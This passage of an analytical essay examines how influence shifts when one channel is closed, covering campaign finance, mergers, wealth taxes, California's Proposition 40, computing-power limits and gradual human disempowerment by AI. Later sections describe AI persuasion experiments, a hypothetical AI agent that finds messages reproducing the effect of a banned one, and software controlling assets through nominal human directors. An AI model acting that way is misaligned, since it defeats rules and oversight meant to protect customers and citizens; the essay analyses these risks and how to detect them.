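No law or equation fixes the total amount of political influence. A donor who reaches a contribution limit can keep the rest of the money, so political spending is more like emissions under a carbon tax than emissions under a cap. Hall found that bans on corporate contributions changed the balance of seats, which would be hard to explain if donors always regained all the influence they lost.

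The total influence over a decision does resemble a conserved quantity. Somebody wins each election and somebody decides each bill, so if one side has less say over the result, another has more. When the cap in Che and Gale's model makes the stronger lobbyist less likely to win, the weaker one becomes more likely to. But this influence has moved to a different actor, which is often the purpose of such a cap. For the hydraulic theory to hold, it would have to return to the same actor through another channel.

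### Backfires

Closing a channel can backfire by pushing a donor into another that gives her more influence. She may not have used that channel before the law changed because of its setup cost. Suppose the donor who buys 100 units of influence for 100 units of money has a second channel that costs 80 to set up and then 0.5 per unit. There she would buy 200 units of influence for 180. Because the value she places on influence is logarithmic, the second hundred is worth only 69 to her, less than the extra 80 she would spend, so she stays where she is. If a law then closes her old channel, she switches and buys 200 units. She is worse off than before, but her influence has doubled, so the ratio is 2.

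This could happen in politics only if the new channel were expensive to build and cheap to use, and the donor wanted influence badly enough to build it. A media company or a think tank might qualify. None of the eight cases shows this happening, though several include what looks like a backfire.

Campaign finance provides the most examples of possible backfires, but they are measured in dollars spent rather than influence gained. The backfire that Che and Gale's model predicts did not appear in the laboratory. Companies that had reached the contribution limits did a lot of extra lobbying, and the Tsakopoulos family spent heavily on Angelides, but neither case shows that the spender gained influence.

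In Bogotá, the estimated net increase in crime is too uncertain to count as a backfire. Google's market share grew after the GDPR, but its reach shrank, so that isn't a backfire either. In Sullivan's simulations, caps on delivery commissions cause a net loss to society, but this doesn't mean that the apps recovered more than the caps took from them.

A rule requiring human review could increase software's influence even if nobody tries to evade it. Green fears that agencies adopt systems they would have rejected without the promise of a reviewer. Nobody has counted how many agencies have done this.

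Bank conduits are the most convincing case of a backfire. The risk only changed its legal form, but the harm probably grew because conduits relied on investors who were much more likely to run than insured depositors. Even this backfire was limited to the assets in conduits, so the capital requirement may still have made each bank safer as a whole.

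## Reducing concentrated resources instead of closing channels

A donor who loses one channel can move the money she spent on it to another. If the government reduced her money instead, she would have less for every channel and no freed-up money to move. The same applies to data or computing power that a company uses in several channels.

The donor with three channels has influence proportional to the square root of her budget, so halving the budget multiplies her influence by √0.5, or about 0.71, whichever channels are open.

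| Channels open | Influence with 100 units of money | Influence with 50 units | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 37.4 | 26.5 | −29% |
| Middle and weakest | 22.4 | 15.8 | −29% |
| Weakest only | 10.0 | 7.1 | −29% |

However, the cuts have to be large. Closing her best channel lowers her influence by 40%, and the government would have to take 64 of her 100 units to lower it as much. Taking 5 units would lower it by only 2.5%.

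The example also assumes that she spends her whole budget on influence, and very rich people don't. In 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to a political campaign in California, which was 0.04% of his fortune of about $260 billion. He could have given the same amount with half the fortune. Reducing someone's resources therefore reduces their spending on influence only if they run short of money or have less to gain from influence. Few billionaires will run short, but a company may well have less to gain when it is smaller or has more competitors, and evidence on mergers gives a way to test this.

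### Mergers and lobbying

Suppose two American companies make the same product and a tariff on imports lets them both charge more. Because they compete, some of the benefit goes to their customers. A merged company would keep more of it, so it would have more reason to lobby for the tariff. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) explains this with a model. In the simplest version of the model, a favorable rule is worth one-eighth more to a merged company than to the two rivals together.

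They tested the idea on large American companies, most of them publicly traded, from 1999 to 2017. They added together the lobbying of companies that later merged, even for the years before the merger, so that combining two budgets would not look like an increase. Mergers don't happen at random, though. A company that expects a fight in Congress might both buy a rival and hire lobbyists. So the researchers used two methods:

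- An event study compared each group of companies before and after it merged, allowing for revenue, trends in the industry and the election calendar.
- An exposure design used the fact that mergers come in waves. It predicted how many mergers a company would make from the industries in which it earned its revenue, and looked at the lobbying that followed.

The average merger raised lobbying by about $70,000 per half-year in the event study and by $140,000 to $180,000 in the exposure design. That is roughly 15% to 35% of what merging companies normally spent. The effect was larger when the companies were big or in the same industry, as the model predicts. Trade associations also lobbied more after mergers in their industries. Campaign contributions seem to have risen too, but by much less, and not every estimate was statistically significant.

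Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that lobbying increased in the six months before a merger, as it might have if the companies had been seeking permission to merge. The merged companies also didn't talk more about political risk in calls with investors, which suggests that they weren't just defending themselves against new critics. However, a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues cite, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. The merger evidence is probably better, because industries differ in many other ways, but it measures spending rather than influence.

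Splitting a company also might not reverse the effect. Once a company had its own lobbying team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years. If a court split such a company in two, each half might have its own lobbying team. In a VoxEU column, Cowgill and colleagues describe antitrust as a complement to rules on lobbying and campaign finance.

### Wealth taxes in Scandinavia

A wealth tax is the most direct way to shrink a private fortune, and the owner's most obvious response is to leave. In *Taxing top wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026) used official Scandinavian records to measure how many do. When the top tax rate rose by one percentage point, the number of wealthy taxpayers fell by about 2%. More than 20% of those who owed the tax in Sweden and Denmark owned businesses, according to the paper's 2024 draft, and those businesses suffered when their owners left. But across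 the whole economy, employment fell by only 0.02% and investment by only 0.07%.

If 100 equally rich people face an extra 1% tax and two of them leave, the tax still applies to 98% of their wealth, so emigration at that rate would hardly weaken it.

People who stay in a country with a wealth tax may save less or hide some of what they own. Denmark had one of the world's highest wealth taxes until it cut the tax and then abolished it between 1989 and 1997. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, by Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, found that the tax clearly affected how much wealth people built up, especially the very rich. Slower growth of fortunes, which a finance minister would see as a drawback, is the purpose of the tax for someone worried about concentrated influence.

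The Scandinavian results may not apply to the founders of technology companies. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) point out in *California Billionaires* that most European wealth taxes exempted a business if its owner still helped to manage it, which would shelter most billionaires' wealth. The largest fortunes also grow much faster than these taxes could reduce them. After inflation, the average wealth of California's richest 0.0002% of families grew by 8.5% a year from 1982 to 2026, while average family income grew by 1.4%. A 1% annual tax would have slowed the growth of those fortunes to about 7.4%. Keeping them in line with average income would have required an annual tax of about 6.5%. These tax calculations are rough because the families in the group changed over time. But a 6.5% tax is far above the one-point increase in the Scandinavian estimate, and it might cause much more migration.

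### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 California voters considered Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. Billionaires could have paid it over five years, and most of the money would have gone to health care. In July the state had about 250 billionaires, who together owned $2.3 trillion. The tax would have applied to those who lived in California on January 1, 2026. The union behind the measure had filed its final text only five weeks before that date, so billionaires had little time to leave.

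Boll and colleagues estimated that the tax would raise about $104 billion, assuming that billionaires avoided 10% of it. Saez had given unpaid advice on its design. The Stanford economists Benjamin Jaros and Joshua Rauh expected only about $30 billion, according to CBS News' *California billionaire tax could leave state with less revenue, Stanford study cautions*. They counted seven billionaires who had publicly left, taking about $540 billion, or 30% of the total wealth. That loss alone would lower the estimate from about $100 billion to $70 billion, so the rest of the gap comes from other assumptions, including unannounced departures.

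The two sides also disagree about who had really left California. Brin and Larry Page, Google's other founder, together own almost a quarter of California billionaires' wealth. Zucman argued that Brin was probably still a resident for tax purposes on January 1, according to IBTimes UK's *California Voters Reject Prop 40 Billionaire Tax After Seven Moguls Fled*.

Their other dispute is about future taxes. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* argues that after one wealth tax, the state could not credibly promise never to pass another, so billionaires would leave to avoid the next one. Boll and colleagues reply that if no further tax followed, those who left would come back or new fortunes would replace theirs. Whether any of the seven now return will be weak evidence, since some will have settled elsewhere.

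When a billionaire leaves a state, their influence there falls less than the state's tax revenue does. Brin moved his residence to Nevada in late 2025, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*, and still became the largest donor to the campaign against the tax in California.

Opponents raised about $389 million, compared with $33 million for supporters. Some 80 donors gave more than $333 million of the opposition's money to one committee, Building a Better California. About two dozen of the billionaires or their representatives held a call every Tuesday for months and pressed one another to give more. In the last six weeks, more than two-thirds of the committee's donations came as shares, part of the wealth the measure would have taxed. Donating the shares directly spared the donors the capital gains tax they would have owed if they had sold them first.

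This spending made financial sense for them. A 5% tax on Brin's $260 billion would be $13 billion. If he still owed it, his $102 million would have paid for itself by lowering the measure's chance of success by 0.8 percentage points.

The donors also paid to put rival measures on the ballot. The union then had to spend most of its money early in the year on gathering signatures, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*, and had little left to answer the advertising. One rival measure, Proposition 42, bans new state taxes on personal assets other than real estate. It would have canceled the billionaire tax if both had passed and Proposition 42 had won more votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026).

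Voters rejected Proposition 40, with 52% against it, and approved Proposition 42 with just over 51%. For now, the attempt to reduce these fortunes has left them better protected than before, because state lawmakers cannot reverse the ban. Supporters of a wealth tax will have to persuade voters to lift it, perhaps in 2028.

The money may not have decided the result. Governor Newsom, the state's medical association and a large teachers' union also opposed the tax (CBS News). Voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million that year, in campaigns that cost far less, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Californians also extended a tax on incomes above $371,000, so they may be more comfortable taxing income than assets. But the billionaire tax led by three points in an October poll and lost by about four, a swing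 that a campaign of this size could plausibly have caused.

Income taxes are a poor substitute if the aim is to reduce the largest fortunes. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin owed no California income tax on their wealth in Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they sold no shares and received no dividends or pay from the company.

### Breaking up companies

A break-up divides a company's resources without taking them from its shareholders. In 1984 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case. They became seven regional companies, and AT&T's shareholders received shares in all of them, so the settlement changed the management of the telephone network much more than the distribution of wealth.

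The merger research suggests that a break-up reduces the incentive to lobby mainly when the new companies compete with one another. The seven regional companies at first served different parts of the country, so each still had a local monopoly to protect. Several later merged, and in 2005 one bought AT&T and took its name. A break-up that is meant to last therefore needs strict control of later mergers.

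In the American case over Google's search monopoly, the government wanted the company to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale, but he restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google keeps the data it shares, but that data can become less of an advantage once competitors have it too.

Selling Chrome would also have left most of Google's other interests in place. In *Google's Hidden Empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) counted more than 6,000 companies that Google had acquired, supported or invested in. The number exaggerates Google's control, since supporting a start-up is different from owning it. But it shows why a regulator who measures power in one market at a time could miss much of it. Blankertz and colleagues blame this narrow approach for the authorities' failure to stop Google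 from buying DoubleClick, an advertising company, and Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers.

### Counting computing power

It is hard to tax or divide an asset without a reliable valuation. In February 2026, investors valued the AI company Anthropic at $380 billion. In May, investors paid $29 billion for 3% of it, which implied a value of about $965 billion. An official valuing a founder's shares would have reached very different figures in those two months.

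Computing power is easier to measure. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so regulators could start with their sales records. Anyone who runs tens of thousands of chips also needs large buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Much of this computing power belongs to a few American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Ownership of the chips also overlaps with private wealth. According to Boll and colleagues, Page, Brin, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia held 41% of California billionaires' wealth in July 2026, nearly all of it in their own companies. A limit on one company's computing power might therefore also reduce its founder's fortune, if investors expected lower profits.

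A limit only on how many chips a company owns would be easy to avoid. Suppose the limit is 40,000 and a company has 100,000. It could sell 60,000 to investors and rent them back the next day. It would still control all 100,000, much as a bank still bears the risk of loans that it moves off its books and guarantees. The limit would have to count every chip a company can use, including rented ones. Regulators would also have to revise the limit often, because a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can do the same work with half the chips.

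One advantage of targeting chips is that they wear out or become obsolete within several years, so a government could reduce a company's stock by limiting new purchases, without seizing the chips the company already has.

### Who takes over the stock

If the government takes a resource from one powerful owner, someone else may end up with it. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026) reports that in Hungary, where political power was already highly concentrated, well-connected groups often bought land with state credit and then collected a larger share of the European Union's farm subsidies. As ownership changed hands, markets became more concentrated, and profits rose in farming, construction and finance. Institutional restraints slowed this process in Czechia. The evidence is only suggestive, as the study notes, but it is a good reason to ask who will own a resource after a reform.

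Measures to reduce concentrated resources differ in who gains from them. Proposition 40 would have spent 90% of its revenue on health care, spreading the money among many hospitals, clinics and patients. A limit on buying chips transfers no chips to anyone, although it could help rivals that are below the limit. The danger to citizens is greatest when a government keeps the resource, since a state that controlled AI wealth might need them less.

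### Giving other people more influence

A government can also leave the strongest actor's resources alone and add to everyone else's. Suppose a donor's influence depends on her share of all political spending. If she spends 100 and everyone else together spends 100, her share is one-half. It falls to one-third if a law halves her spending or if the government doubles what everyone else can spend. But she may respond by spending more, which Brin could easily have afforded.

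The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed this kind of reform in their 2002 book *Voting with Dollars*. As *What Ails Us?* (BeVier, 2003) explains, every registered voter could open an account with $50 of public money, called Patriot dollars. In a year with all three races, $10 would be for House candidates, $15 for the Senate and $25 for the presidency. If 100 million people used the full amount, campaigns would receive $5 billion.

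Private donations would remain legal, up to $5,000 for a House race and $100,000 for a presidential one, but they would go through a blind trust. People who hadn't given could claim they had, so a candidate would not know whom to reward. Ackerman and Ayres compare this "secret donation booth" to the secret ballot, which makes votes hard to buy because the buyer can't check how anyone voted.

The booth would not hide independent spending, so Angelides could have seen the Tsakopoulos family's television advertisements even if he had not known about their donations. Since Patriot dollars would go only to candidates, parties and committees that support candidates, the union behind Proposition 40 could not have used them for its campaign.

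BeVier doubts that the money would make people more interested in politics. She thinks voters have incentives to ignore politics, so most deals with special interests go unnoticed however campaigns are financed. She would rather make government decisions easier for the public to follow.

Seattle has tried a version of the idea since 2017, giving residents four $25 vouchers each for city elections. Fewer than a tenth of them used the vouchers in the early elections, which supports BeVier's doubts about participation. But a few thousand vouchers can pay for a local campaign, so a candidate doesn't need most residents to take part. In 2019, Seattle-based Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a group that spent independently on the city council elections, and most of the candidates the group supported lost. The gift became an issue in the election, so it is hard to say how much the vouchers helped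 the winners.

Vouchers also give rich people less reason to fight back. Seattle pays for its program with a small property tax, whereas Proposition 40 could have cost Brin $13 billion.

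## Economic, political and cultural routes to disempowerment by AI

If a government taxes AI wealth and pays it out to citizens, they depend less on companies and more on the government. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to answer the natural objection that the economy, the state and culture should keep one another in check. According to this objection, if AI made companies less responsive to people, voters could have the state regulate them, and if the state stopped responding to people, public opinion could force it to.

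One argument is that the economy, politics and culture are linked, so influence in one can be used to gain influence in another, whatever the purpose. For example, a company restrained by a law can spend money to get the law changed. A loss of human influence in one system therefore makes losses in the others more likely, even if the systems change at different speeds. AI may also be better than people at finding ways to use these links.

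Using one system to correct another also makes people rely more on the system doing the correcting. If a state regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect the public, it gains more power over what citizens can learn about the state. Giving voters more direct control over the state would limit that power, but it would also give whoever shapes voters' opinions more influence over the state.

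Finally, similar incentives affect the economy, politics and culture at once. Companies and states adopt AI to keep up with rivals, and some people with AI companions want to reduce the stigma attached to them. Humans could lose influence without any of these groups wanting that to happen.

### When citizens live on AI profits

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and most people have money to spend because they work. If AI did the work, government payments would let people go on influencing the economy as customers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the effect on politics, because a government that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive and cooperative.

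Here is an invented country before and after AI takes over most of its work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Paid by citizens | $80 billion | $30 billion |
| Paid by companies | $20 billion | $270 billion |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of citizens' tax payments stop | 8% | 1% |
| Share of citizens' income that comes from the state | 20% | 90% |

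Citizens may be much richer afterwards, but a tax strike that would once have cost the government 8% of its revenue now costs it 1%, and the government can take away 90% of a striker's income. If three AI companies paid all the company taxes in equal shares, each could remove 30% of the government's revenue by moving abroad, so the companies would gain leverage over the government as well.

The payments cause only part of this change. People who lose their wages lose their leverage as taxpayers whether or not the government supports them, and without support they would lose their leverage as customers too. The example is therefore a weak argument against redistribution, and a much better one for protecting political rights separately, before wages fall.

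### Evidence from states funded by oil

Oil offers the closest existing test, because it can bring a government a lot of money while employing few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would lose 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people and bring governments less money, did not have this effect.

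The damage was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year lost 0.93 points within five years if its annual income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

Ross also tested whether taxes explain the effect. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and purchases were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. His measure also combined personal and corporate taxes, so it doesn't separate a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits from one funded by its citizens' income tax, a distinction that Kulveit and colleagues' example depends on.

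A more basic objection is that oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil holds back democracy. Ross had also reported, in a footnote, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he made this kind of comparison.

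In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries, and oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries did. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also found the post-1980 effect when they compared each country with itself over time.

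This supports Kulveit and colleagues fairly well, because oil seems to have mattered politically only once governments received the money. But the evidence is mostly about dictatorships that did not become democracies, rather than democracies that broke down. Norway stayed democratic after finding a great deal of oil. The danger is therefore probably greatest where citizens have few rights when the AI profits arrive. The comparison could also be too optimistic, because oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI might replace many of them.

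### Human oversight and limits on AI ownership

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, partly because each one sacrifices benefits that anyone who gets around it can gain. When one route to influence is closed, how much influence returns through another also depends on the other route's cost and quality.

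Cursory human review costs far less than careful review. Suppose a careful review takes ten minutes and the reviewer earns $30 an hour. A million reviews then cost $5 million. At ten seconds each, they cost about $83,000, and the records show the same number of human decisions. Influence moves from the reviewers to whoever sets the software's thresholds. As AI improves, the temptation to cut reviews short grows, because waiting for a reviewer also means giving up a faster and perhaps better decision. If this displacement were happening, inspectors would see more cases per reviewer, shorter reviews, and reviewers approving errors that the inspectors had planted.

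A ban on AI systems owning property would at first remove very little influence, since software generally can't own property in its own name today. It would also be easy to avoid, because a company could hold the assets and have a human director who does whatever the software recommends. The software would still control the assets under a different legal form, as the banks did with their conduits. If the director charged $20,000 a year and the company held $50 million, the fee would be 0.04% of the assets annually.

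An ownership register would show nothing wrong. Better signs would be directors who each run hundreds of companies and almost never reject a recommendation, or companies with large sales and no staff. The ban might still be worth having, because a court can hold a human owner responsible and the owner can stop using the software. But regulators would learn more from two of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose: the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI spends without supervision.

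### Taxes on AI revenue

A company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $200 million under a 2% tax and $2 billion under a 20% tax. The higher rate would raise more money but also make avoidance worth ten times as much. To avoid the tax, the company might include AI free with another product and report the revenue under that product's name, which would cost little compared with moving its staff and data centers abroad. If companies were relabeling their revenue this way, reported AI revenue would stop growing while their use of AI chips kept rising.

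Even a company that pays the tax in full can gain influence from it. Once the government depends on the revenue, the company can threaten to leave whenever lawmakers consider a rule it dislikes. This influence would not appear in tax records, because the company has paid everything it owes. To detect it, researchers would have to check whether laws favored the largest taxpayers more often as their share of revenue grew.

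The state has more power over people if an official can stop their payments than if the payments are guaranteed by a law that is hard to repeal. Kulveit and colleagues would also spend some of the revenue on subsidizing human participation in key sectors. That might preserve some of the need for people, though employers could collect the subsidy and give their human workers nothing important to do.

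A tax in one country may also push AI businesses to other countries. If some countries give up economic growth to protect human influence, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

### Limits on AI persuasion

Experiments have tested persuasion more directly than any of the other routes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about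 something unrelated, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

In the other experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers also tested a restriction similar to one a law could impose. The AI systems had been sending replies of almost 300 words in under a second. When their replies were limited to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. The limit probably worked because it cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Limiting length and speed therefore looks more promising than labeling messages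 as AI-generated, which earlier research has not found to make them less persuasive.

But the capped AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a campaign could run many copies of it. The cap lowered the effect of each conversation from about 13.9 points to 9.7. A campaign that had planned 100,000 conversations would need about 143,000 to produce the same total shift in opinion, which would make the displacement ratio 1. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so paying humans £30 an hour to hold the extra 43,000 would cost about £300,000. A campaign using AI would not pay those wages, so its main difficulty would be finding another 43,000 people willing to talk.

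That may be very difficult, because the participants had volunteered for a paid study and few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. Identity checks on messaging services can also keep campaigns from reaching people. If a campaign could find only 10,000 more people, the ratio would be about 0.23.

If a law also limited the number of conversations, campaigners could have volunteers send messages written by AI. Influence could also move to the companies that own general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use every week. These companies can decide which positions their chatbots will argue for. Doing so costs them almost nothing, because the users come to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this control would give AI suppliers power even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

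Displacement would leave some traces, such as shorter messages from more accounts, or volunteers who all write alike. Researchers could also ask the major chatbots the same questions every month, particularly about laws that affect their owners, to see whether the answers shift in the owners' favor.

The importance of these effects depends partly on how long they last. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has little lasting influence. A chatbot that someone consults every day might have more, but the researchers did not test that.

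Legal limits on AI persuasion could also hurt small charities and local activists. Cheap AI persuasion might help them compete with rich opponents, who could still afford human persuaders.

### Cheaper and faster displacement

AI can make it much easier to set up a new channel. The elite debaters had an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience, and eight more hours of coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI systems needed only written instructions. Easier setup should raise displacement ratios and make backfires more likely. AI may also help regulators look for evasion.

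AI could also shorten the adjustment. Suppose a lender tells an AI agent to sell as many loans as the law allows, and a new rule then bans one kind of sales message. The agent tries hundreds of other messages and keeps those that sell best, including some that have the same effect on customers as the banned one. Within a week the rule has lost much of its effect. No manager planned this, and perhaps none knows about it. A regulator looking for intent to evade the rule would find none, so it would have to measure the effect on customers.

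### Criticism of gradual disempowerment

Critics doubt that people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that would slow it. People organize when they feel threatened, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they struck in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. If a forecast of disempowerment is widely believed, people might also act early and help prevent it. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI so differently that a single smooth, worldwide decline in human influence seems unlikely.

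The defeat of the AI moratorium in 2025, when governors and attorneys general objected before it could take effect, supports this criticism. But resistance can also fail. According to the same critique, the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and disempowerment could continue for a long time before anything interrupts it. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios still needed them. A strike by people AI has already replaced would achieve much less, so much depends on whether people organize while employers and governments still rely on them.

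There is also evidence that institutions can restrain one another. For example, an American judge stopped Apple from charging 27% on purchases outside its App Store. The court did not depend on Apple for its budget, and this kind of independence makes it much less likely that all institutions fail at once. Suppose three institutions each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. If all three depend on the same AI companies for money and advice, and so fail together, the chance is 20%. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect more shared dependence, but they do not show how much.

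The career advice organization 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is. It lists several reasons for doubt, including that there may be no good solutions and that advanced AI may help people solve the problem. AI advisers could help citizens follow a complicated budget or notice a loophole, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But if a few companies supplied all the delegates, those companies would gain another channel of influence, so people would need a way to check whose interests their delegate served.

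It is also uncertain how bad disempowerment would be. People might live happily in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or might knowingly choose to hand over control. Evidence about displacement is relevant to whether they could change their minds later, since they would need some channel for taking back control, but it can't settle whether such a future would be good.
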